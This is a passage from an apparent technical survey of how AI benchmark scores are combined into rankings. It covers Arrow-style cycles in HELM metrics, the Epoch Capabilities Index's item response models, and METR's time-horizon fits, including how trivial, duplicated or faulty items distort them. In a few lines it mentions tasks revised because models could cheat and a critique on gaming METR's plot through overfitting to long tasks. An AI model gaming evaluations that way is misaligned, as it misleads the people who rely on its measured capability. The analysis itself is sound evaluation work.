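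The trade-off arises mainly because a ranking is more stable when the models finish in the same order on every task. If model A beats model B on every task, neither reweighting the tasks nor adding other models can put B ahead. If each model wins some tasks, the result depends on how much each task counts. Redundant tasks therefore make a ranking look more stable, and a benchmark made of copies of one task is perfectly stable. Stability alone is a poor reason to trust a benchmark, because a tester can get it by measuring the same thing many times.

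### When majority votes work

Gordienko and colleagues used HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU to study when Arrow's problem goes away. Their voters are metrics, such as accuracy, response time and answer length, rather than items or subjects. On the formal logic subject, for example, accuracy ranks GPT-4 first, Qwen1.5 second and GPT-3.5 third. The order by response time is Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the order by answer length is GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. By two metrics to one, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

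Cycles like this appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, a subject counted if any three of six metrics produced a cycle among any three models, so each subject had up to about 30,000 chances to count. In a broader analysis with chosen and random groups of three to nine models, the majority vote gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With three metrics, the share of consistent rankings fell from 98% for groups of three models to 80% for groups of nine.

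Average ranks avoid cycles, but they again make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one of the 105 original pairs changed order. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's.

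They then tested three conditions, each of which guarantees that majority votes give a consistent ranking that doesn't depend on other models. The first two guarantee this only if the number of metrics is odd.

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models can be arranged on a line so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. A line from small to large models might work, with speed favouring one end and accuracy the other.
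- **Group-separable rankings:** in any selection of three or more models, there is a group that every metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-agreement:** any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

At least one condition held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. The share of single-peaked rankings depended heavily on the metrics, falling from 99.98% with three versions of accuracy to 39.79% with one version of accuracy plus time and length. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent majority ranking. In a separate test on 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine learning repository, four met at least one condition, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking.

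Pass/fail items are much easier to combine into a ranking than metrics. Each item can be treated as a ballot that ranks the models that pass it above the models that fail it, with ties within each group. Model A then beats model B by majority exactly when A passes more items, so the majority ranking is the same as the ranking by percent correct and cannot contain a cycle. Trivial and impossible items do not affect this ranking because they tie all the models. The difficulties begin when a tester groups items into tasks and keeps only each task's ranking of the models.

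Under majority voting over tasks, near-trivial tasks still count in full, so B still beats A by three tasks to two. A tolerance for small gaps would help. Gordienko and colleagues used one when searching for cycles, ignoring differences between almost equal scores. If the tester ignored gaps under half a point, the three easy tasks would drop out and A would win by two tasks to none. But the tester has to choose the tolerance, and small gaps can add up. With scores of 99.0, 99.4 and 99.8, each neighbouring pair would tie, but the highest score would still beat the lowest.

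### HELM's move to mean scores

Some of HELM's later leaderboards went back to averaging scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by their mean score on seven Arabic benchmarks, and a leaderboard for very long inputs, launched in September 2025, also uses the mean score. Neither announcement explains the choice. A likely reason is that, as Liang and colleagues had acknowledged, a mean win rate can be interpreted only alongside the list of models compared. It also changes whenever that list does, while a mean score stays the same when new models are added.

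The objection to averaging different metrics still applies to the long-input leaderboard. Its five tasks include answering questions, scored by matching text, and summarizing novels, scored by word overlap with a reference. The best and worst of the 11 models' scores are 0.35 apart on one of the question tasks but 0.066 apart on the summaries, so the summaries have much less influence on the ranking.

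GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and mean win rate, but the places below it depend on which is used. If we calculate mean win rates from the published table, counting ties as half-wins, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth place to second and GPT-4.1 mini falls from second to fifth. Some of Maverick's wins are tiny, such as 0.161 to 0.160 against GPT-4.1 mini on the summaries, and Stanford CRFM used only 100 items per task. The two models' mean scores are also close, at 0.519 for Maverick and 0.530 for GPT-4.1 mini, so neither ranking is good evidence about which model is better.

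## The Epoch Capabilities Index: item response models

Mean scores and win rates compare models fairly only if the models have taken the same tests, and models released over several years haven't. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, puts old and new models on one scale by estimating how hard each benchmark is. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items from the same table of results.

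### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, present in detail. If an AI model has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the chance of a pass is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 75% when ability is 1.1 units higher than difficulty and 99% when ability is 4.6 units higher. The units are called logits because ability minus difficulty, θ − b, equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)).

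The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

An item with high discrimination separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it, whereas scores on an item with low discrimination rise only gradually with ability.

The Rasch formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula for chatbot battles, with an item in place of the opposing chatbot. Truong and Koyejo prove that, under the Rasch formula, the number of items a model passes contains all the information about its ability. If every model takes every item, the Rasch model therefore ranks them exactly as percent correct does. But it gives different gaps between models, and it can compare models that took different items.

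### How Epoch AI builds the index

Most item response models use results on single questions. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one item, with the average score as the result. The current formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or discrimination. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

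The fit is Bayesian, so it starts from assumptions about plausible values, called priors, and returns a range for each estimate. The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat. Epoch AI moves scores of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%, because the distribution it uses for noise can't produce exact zeros or ones. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

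Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores fill about a fifth of the model-by-benchmark table. They fitted it by least squares with a penalty on extreme values, whereas Epoch AI now uses the Bayesian method. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, it ranked 198 models, with Claude Fable 5 first at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro second at 160.

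The data of Ho and colleagues include old tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which are close to trivial for current models but still separate older ones. The older models, in turn, have scores on some newer tests, and these overlaps connect the scale. The connection is weakest at the top. Ho and colleagues think that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. (METR's time horizon avoids this problem by setting difficulty from human working time.)

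### Why a trivial item drops out

If every model in the table passes an item, lowering the item's estimated difficulty raises the predicted chance of a pass for every model, so the best-fitting estimate goes to minus infinity. The predicted chance is then 100% for every model, whatever its ability, and the item provides no information about which model is better. Likewise, the estimated difficulty of an item that every model fails goes to plus infinity.

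For models A and B, who have 30 and 10 items that only they pass, the Rasch model gives a simple answer. On any one item, the odds of a pass are e^(θA − b) for A and e^(θB − b) for B. If exactly one of them passes, the odds that it was A are

e^(θA − b) / e^(θB − b) = e^(θA − θB).

Conditioning on the number of models that passed each item cancels the item's difficulty. Only the discordant items, which exactly one model passed, then affect the estimate, because a total of zero or two already determines both models' results. The estimate of A's lead is ln(30/10) = 1.10 logits, equivalent to the 191 Elo points from Bradley-Terry with ties dropped. Adding 100 trivial items or 100 impossible items doesn't change it.

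If the tester instead estimates all the difficulties and abilities together, the lead doubles to 2.20. This estimate is biased because each difficulty is based on only two results. Adding more models to the table reduces the bias, and trivial items still have no effect.

### What priors change

Priors can let the trivial items back in. It depends on whether they concern abilities or difficulties.

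A prior on abilities pulls the models towards a common average. If the tester assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, A's lead shrinks from 1.10 to 1.03, with or without the padding.

A prior on difficulties keeps a trivial item's estimated difficulty finite, so each pass becomes some evidence of ability. In the extreme case, where the prior treats all items as equally hard, each model's ability is the log-odds of its accuracy, and the 100 trivial items cut A's lead from 0.98 to 0.81. A more flexible prior, which learns the average and spread of the difficulties from the data, keeps the lead at 1.10 in this example because it can match all four counts exactly before and after the padding. With many models, an exact match is usually impossible, so the padding may still have some effect.

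In the ECI, each item is a whole benchmark, and the flat prior on difficulty comes close to the ideal case. If every model scored 100% on a new benchmark, the fit could assign it a very low difficulty, and the ranking should hardly change. Even a nearly saturated benchmark has little influence. On ARC-AGI, one more ECI point raises an expected score of 50% by about 5 percentage points, but raises an expected score of 99% by only 0.2. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a developer can't get a model onto the list with trivial benchmarks.

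Trivial questions inside a benchmark can distort the gaps between models. Models that score 10%, 50% and 90% are evenly spaced in log-odds. If the benchmark's owner doubles its length with trivial questions, they score 55%, 75% and 95%, and the upper gap becomes about twice the lower one. The fit can lower the benchmark's difficulty and slope, but it can't restore the equal spacing, because the formula has no floor at 50%. Including other benchmarks would reduce the error, and an item response model fitted to individual questions would avoid it.

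Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves makes it count about twice as much, even though no answers change. They used benchmark averages because question-level results are often unavailable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluation developers should publish question-level results.

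### Copies and false precision

Item response models assume local independence, which means that once you know an AI model's ability and an item's difficulty, its results on other items don't help predict whether it will pass. Copied items break this assumption because, if a model answers consistently, you can predict its result on the copy from its result on the original.

| Change to the pool | Items only A passes | Items only B passes | A's lead in logits | 95% interval |
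|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.38 to 1.81 |
| 100 trivial or impossible items added | 30 | 10 | 1.10 | 0.38 to 1.81 |
| Every item duplicated | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.59 to 1.60 |
| Three copies of each B-only item added | 30 | 40 | −0.29 | −0.76 to 0.19 |

Duplicating every item narrows the interval by almost a third, just as it inflates McNemar's statistic. Duplicating some items more than others changes which model is ahead, as it does for percent correct.

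The two-parameter model can make the effect of duplicates worse. Ten copies of one question give identical results, so the fit may assign them all a high discrimination. They then count for even more than ten ordinary items, and the estimated ability shifts towards skill at that one question.

Questions don't have to be copies for this to matter. If a model does better than expected on one question about birds, it will probably do better than expected on the next. Suppose that the unexplained parts of the results have an average correlation of r, and that all items are equally informative. Then n items carry as much information as

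n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.001, which is a tiny correlation, 1,000 items are worth about 500, and no number of items is worth more than 1,000. Extra questions therefore bring diminishing returns, while the usual formula for the margin of error keeps shrinking as if they were all independent.

*How Many Items Do You Really Need?* (Ramprasath) tested how quickly model rankings settle as items are added. It used six benchmarks, each with 42 to 91 models and 500 to 3,316 items, and compared rankings from part of each benchmark with the full ranking. On 565 MMLU questions, a random 5% (28 questions) gave a rank correlation of 0.78 and a random 20% gave 0.93, so the first 28 questions accounted for most of the agreement with the full ranking.

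Choosing questions by Fisher information worked better. This quantity measures how much an item narrows down a model's ability, and in the two-parameter model it is

a²P(1 − P).

A trivial item provides no information about a model's ability. About 25 items that a model has a 99% chance of passing provide as much information as one item that it has a 50% chance of passing, if all the items have the same discrimination. Ranking models on the most informative 5% of MMLU questions gave a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking on all the questions.

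That figure is probably too optimistic for new models, because Ramprasath appears to have chosen the questions and checked the rankings with the same models. A few items also had estimated discriminations above 100, which would mean that the chance of passing rises from 1% to 99% within a tenth of a logit. With at most 91 models, an item can seem to discriminate this sharply by luck, because the stronger models happened to pass it and the weaker ones failed.

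Shortening worked much less well on BBQ, a safety test that measures social bias, where the best selection of a fifth of the items reached a correlation of only 0.65. Ramprasath attributes this to BBQ covering several kinds of bias, such as age, gender and race, which don't reflect a single ability. If so, similar-looking questions in such a test may be less redundant than they seem.

### One slip against 99 passes

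Item response models need the most care with near-trivial items. The Rasch fit estimates ability by making the differences between actual and predicted results sum to zero. If an AI model has a 99% chance of passing an item, a pass beats the prediction by 0.01 and a failure falls short by 0.99. One failure therefore offsets 99 passes on such items.

Sharply lowering a strong model's estimated ability after one failure is reasonable if the failure is real, because a model that fails once in 100 tries should have a predicted success rate of 99%. But the failure may come from a wrong answer key or a faulty grader, and then the estimate is much too low. On a test of 100 equally hard items, one fewer pass always lowers percent correct by one point, but it lowers estimated ability by 0.04 logits when passes go from 50 to 49 and by 0.70 logits when they go from 99 to 98.

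In a fit to single questions, a wrong answer key that makes every model fail an item does no harm, because the item is then impossible and drops out. Errors that affect only some models do distort the fit. In a fit to benchmark averages, errors that affect every model matter too. If 6.5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model might score 93.5%, and a formula that rises to 100% treats the missing points as a lack of capability. Ho and colleagues note that such errors put a ceiling on scores.

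The standard remedy is an upper asymptote, a maximum chance of success that even the strongest model can't exceed. The four-parameter model has one, along with a minimum for guessing:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where c is the chance of passing by guessing and d is the maximum. With d = 1 and no guessing, this is the two-parameter model. With d = 0.95, a single failure never weighs more than 19 passes on the same kind of item, however strong the model is. The pull of each result also fades to nothing as ability rises, because the formula expects a few failures from everyone.

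If strong models do occasionally fail simple tasks, as they did in Humanity's First Exam, this remedy may wrongly attribute their failures to flaws in the items. In a safety test this could hide rare but real failures, so it would be better to have someone check the suspicious items than to rely on the formula to adjust for them.

### Four parameters for every question

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the four-parameter model to the results of eight strong models and four weaker ones on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Its method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate the four properties of each question. PSN-IRT predicted 80.0% of held-out results correctly, compared with 72.1% for the same formula fitted by maximum likelihood.

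They found widespread saturation. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. The maximum chance of success, which they call feasibility, was lower for questions from the science tests TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond. They suspect this is due to vague or flawed questions.

Zhou and colleagues then compared rankings with the combined human votes of two chatbot arenas. For the strong models alone, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.24 with all 41,871 questions and 0.90 with the 1,000 that had the most Fisher information. With the weaker models included, selecting those questions raised the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.69, because almost any set of questions separates weak models from strong ones.

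The jump from 0.24 to 0.90 is large but based on very few comparisons. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of seven models, which has 21 pairs. A correlation of 0.90 would then mean that 20 pairs were in the same order as in the arenas, and 0.24 would mean 13. The estimates for single questions are also fragile, since each question's four properties are estimated from at most 12 results. These estimates were fairly stable when Zhou and colleagues retrained on random parts of the pool, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the full estimates. But that test kept the same models and mix of questions, so it is weak evidence about what happens when someone pads the pool on purpose.

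### Finding faulty items in the results

Item response theory can also help testers find bad items. Benchmark results are commonly reported as one average per model. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that if this average contains all the information about a model's ability, and local independence holds, the results must follow the Rasch model. Models that pass one item should then be at least as likely as others to pass any other item. An item that correlates negatively with the rest is suspicious, because better models seem to fail it more often.

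Experts reviewed the 50 items that this method ranked most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks, which had results from 40 to 91 models. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those items had real flaws. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the reviewer found 16 bad questions that an earlier audit had missed.

Many of the faults were in the grading. The answer to one question was a total price in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Such items are easy for every model, but they penalise those that write out the cents. On a nearly saturated test, these faults can change rankings greatly. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the earlier audit's corrections and second from the top afterwards.

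One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test with 5,693 prompts, uses heavy slang to request a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, as a character in a graphic novel. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety results than models that understood the request.

The method can miss faulty items in a padded test. An item that every model passes or every model fails has no correlation with anything, so if a wrong answer key makes every model fail an item, the method doesn't detect it. Copies of a faulty item agree with one another, which makes each of them look less faulty. The method also needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

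Truong and colleagues show that valid items can correlate negatively if they draw on different skills, so a negative correlation doesn't prove a fault, either. Deleting every flagged item without review would make the test more uniform and might remove the only questions about a skill that most models lack.

### Can one number describe a model?

The advantages of item response models described so far assume that a single ability lies behind the results. If more than one ability does, the comparison between two AI models again depends on which items the test includes. Suppose the 30 items that only A passes are about coding and the 10 that only B passes are about writing. If the tester adds enough writing questions, none trivial or duplicate, to give B another 20 that only it passes, A's lead falls from ln(30/10) = 1.10 to ln(30/30) = 0, even though neither model has changed.

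Epoch AI has decent evidence for a single capability scale. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation.

The correlations are high partly because the models differ so much in strength, as with the agent benchmarks behind Harbor-Index. Among models of similar strength, the exceptions matter more. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. They also cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Ramprasath's comparison gives weaker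 support for a second dimension. A statistical model with two abilities fitted all six benchmarks best by one standard criterion, but the Rasch model fitted best by another that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

The index is therefore much better for measuring long trends than for ranking models with similar scores. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and its 90% intervals for several early reasoning models are 3 to 5 points wide. The choice of benchmarks can't easily explain a trend that large. Claude Fable 5's one-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 equaled less than four weeks of progress at that rate, and a few more coding or vision benchmarks could plausibly have reversed it. Epoch AI also refits all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even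 when its own results don't.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a reader who cares about one of these domains doesn't have to rely on the general index. But each separate index uses fewer benchmarks, and a model needs only two scores between 5% and 95% in a domain to get a score on that domain's index. Each benchmark therefore counts for more, as do any copies or faulty items in it.

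## METR's time horizon: difficulty fixed by human working time

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' results. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead sets difficulty in advance by timing people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the resulting score, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

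The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or an expert's estimate if there are no usable times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where P is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

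80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's horizon depends heavily on the tasks, but not on which other models METR has tested, because METR fits each model separately.

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 were software tasks from a collection called HCAST, lasting from 1 minute to 30 hours. Another seven, from RE-Bench, were machine learning research problems of eight hours each. The remaining 66, called SWAA, took people 1 to 30 seconds. One SWAA task is to pick the shell script from four files, one of which is named "run.sh". Kwa and colleagues added these very short tasks to measure models from before 2023, such as GPT-2, whose horizon was 2 seconds. They are trivial or nearly so for current models.

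### One failed minute

A one-minute task that every model passes can't drop out as it would in an item response model, because human working time fixes its difficulty. Its effect on the fit depends on how far the result is from the curve's prediction.

Suppose a strong model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, once each. It passes all ten 15-minute tasks, nine of the 1-hour tasks, seven of the 4-hour tasks and four of the 16-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve gives a 50% horizon of 10.0 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes. If the tester adds ten one-minute tasks and the model passes them all, both horizons move by less than 1%, because the curve already predicted a 99.9% chance of success on each.

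If it fails one of the ten, the 50% horizon rises to 14.7 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 1 hour 24 minutes. Under the old curve, the chance of failing a one-minute task was about 1 in 900. The new fit raises that chance by flattening the slope, which lowers predicted success on short tasks and raises it on long ones. The old and new curves cross at about 6 hours, where both predict 63% success, so horizons for success rates above 63% get shorter and those for lower rates get longer.

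| Results in the example | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 40 tasks | 1.05 | 10.0 h | 2 h 40 min |
| Ten one-minute tasks added, all passed | 1.06 | 9.9 h | 2 h 42 min |
| Ten one-minute tasks added, one failed | 0.59 | 14.7 h | 1 h 24 min |
| The same failure, with the ten weighted as one family | 0.84 | 11.1 h | 2 h 8 min |
| The same failure, with the slope held at 1.06 | 1.06 | 8.3 h | 2 h 16 min |
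| Original 40 tasks, one more 16-hour task passed | 0.91 | 13.5 h | 2 h 56 min |

Failing a one-minute task therefore raises the headline number more than passing another 16-hour task does. For a weaker model, the two curves can cross below 50%, in which case the same kind of failure lowers both horizons.

METR (2026) found the same effect in real results from Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon at the time of the analysis in March. When METR changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the upper end of the suite.

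An error in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 3, 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A broken one-minute task stays in METR's fit at one minute even if every model fails it, and it flattens every model's curve. This is one reason METR doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability. On its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that these horizons would need many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones.

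METR tried about ten other ways to fit the curve. One multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has some chance of failure. Another uses a single slope for all models. In the example, a single slope makes the failure lower both horizons, as a failure should. It also best predicted results on held-out task families, which is a good reason to use it. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon.

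### Families of tasks

METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task the weight

1 / √(number of tasks in its family).

A family of n tasks therefore has a total weight of √n. If the ten one-minute tasks in the example belong to one family and every other task is its own family, the failure counts for about a third as much, and the 50% horizon rises only to 11.1 hours.

The rule reduces the effect of copies but doesn't eliminate it. If a task is alone in its family and the tester adds eight copies, its total weight rises from 1 to 3, compared with 9 in an unweighted fit. Copying a task in a larger family also lowers the weight of the other tasks. In a family of four, each task has a weight of 1/2. Adding five copies of one task brings the family to nine, which raises that task's total weight to 2 and lowers each of the other three to 1/3. These weights assume that someone has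 labelled the copies correctly, since a copy filed under a new family name gets full weight.

Giving each task a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, would keep copies of a family's only task from adding weight, but twenty different tasks on one theme would also count as one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the square-root rule a heuristic and instead estimate how similar the tasks in a family are. The choice currently makes little difference. METR found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%, as did dropping the SWAA tasks.

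Repeated attempts at one task are another kind of copy. METR usually makes six to eight attempts at each task and fits its curve to the success rate, so extra attempts don't give a task extra weight. The attempts are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model either passed or failed every attempt at a task in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if attempts were independent and succeeded with the probability given by the fitted curve. METR's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole task families, then tasks, then attempts. Copies in the same family therefore don't narrow the interval as they do in McNemar's test.

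### When the suite changes

METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could cheat. The total rose to 228 tasks, and the number that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Horizon on the old suite, in minutes (95% interval) | Horizon on the 1.1 suite (95% interval) | Change |
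|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looked faster, with the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropping from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating a pool without rigid selection criteria. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to chance. Chance alone can have a large effect on the estimates. When METR reran the old tasks on the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and Opus 4.5's fell from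 289 to 270.

The overall trend changes less than any one model's horizon when the set of tasks changes. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, so adding a batch of easy ones raises every model's horizon together and leaves the growth rate much the same. That argument fails when the new tasks are easy for some models and hard for others, as seems to have happened here.

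### A handful of long tasks

Padding with short tasks is a much smaller problem than the shortage of long ones. No task in the 1.1 suite takes more than 30 hours. A model that passed every task would have no finite horizon, because moving the curve further right would always improve the fit. Well before a model passes every task, its horizon depends on a few tasks. In the example, passing one more 16-hour task raises the 50% horizon by more than a third.

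Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what METR's task suite could measure in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for the model, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 tasks in the suite that take people longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

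*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that a developer could raise a model's horizon by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting. METR has checked one version of this possibility by leaving out the suite's public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total and include all five RE-Bench tasks. This changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86% to 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

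Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in simple checks. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 does especially well on optimisation problems of this kind. The evidence doesn't point to gaming, but it shows that a real strength in one type of problem can add almost five hours to a general-sounding score.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It found that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Using a statistical correction for the noise, METR estimated a reduction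 of about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

Task lengths come only from people who succeeded, which may bias horizons in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### Which tasks, and how hard are they?

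Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. Their alternative curves predicted held-out results better, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They warn that difficulty might again level off, or rise sharply, across new, longer tasks.

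GPT-5's results varied even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Replacing some of these tasks with others of the same length could therefore change its time horizon substantially. METR names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice about the curve.

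A broader criticism is that the suite consists of tidy software problems. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted models' ECI scores into METR horizons and compared them with horizons for work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work at Google. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, since METR did not measure these horizons itself, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the conversion alone.

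METR largely accepts the point about tidiness, describing its tasks on its results page as much "cleaner" than real work. The page compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR does not claim that a model with a two-hour horizon can do all two-hour work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths were very different.

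METR also doesn't count a batch of short tasks as one long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. This rule stops a tester from turning redundant items into a long horizon, but it gets harder to apply as tasks grow. Cotra points out that most projects lasting many months can be split into pieces of a few weeks, so there may be few genuine year-long tasks to test.

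METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, longer than any in the 1.1 suite. Results were weaker on work that calls for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A single horizon fitted to both kinds of task would depend on how many of each METR included.

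## Forecasting tournaments: Metaculus and ForecastBench

Forecasting tournaments need new questions every season, because a question no longer tests forecasting once its answer is public. If the gap between AI systems and people narrows, either the forecasters or the questions may have changed. Organisers can't check by rerunning old questions, as METR can rerun old tasks to measure how much a new version of its test has moved a model's time horizon.

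Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions.

### Three scores for one forecast

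The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast:

Brier = (f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. This is an absolute score.

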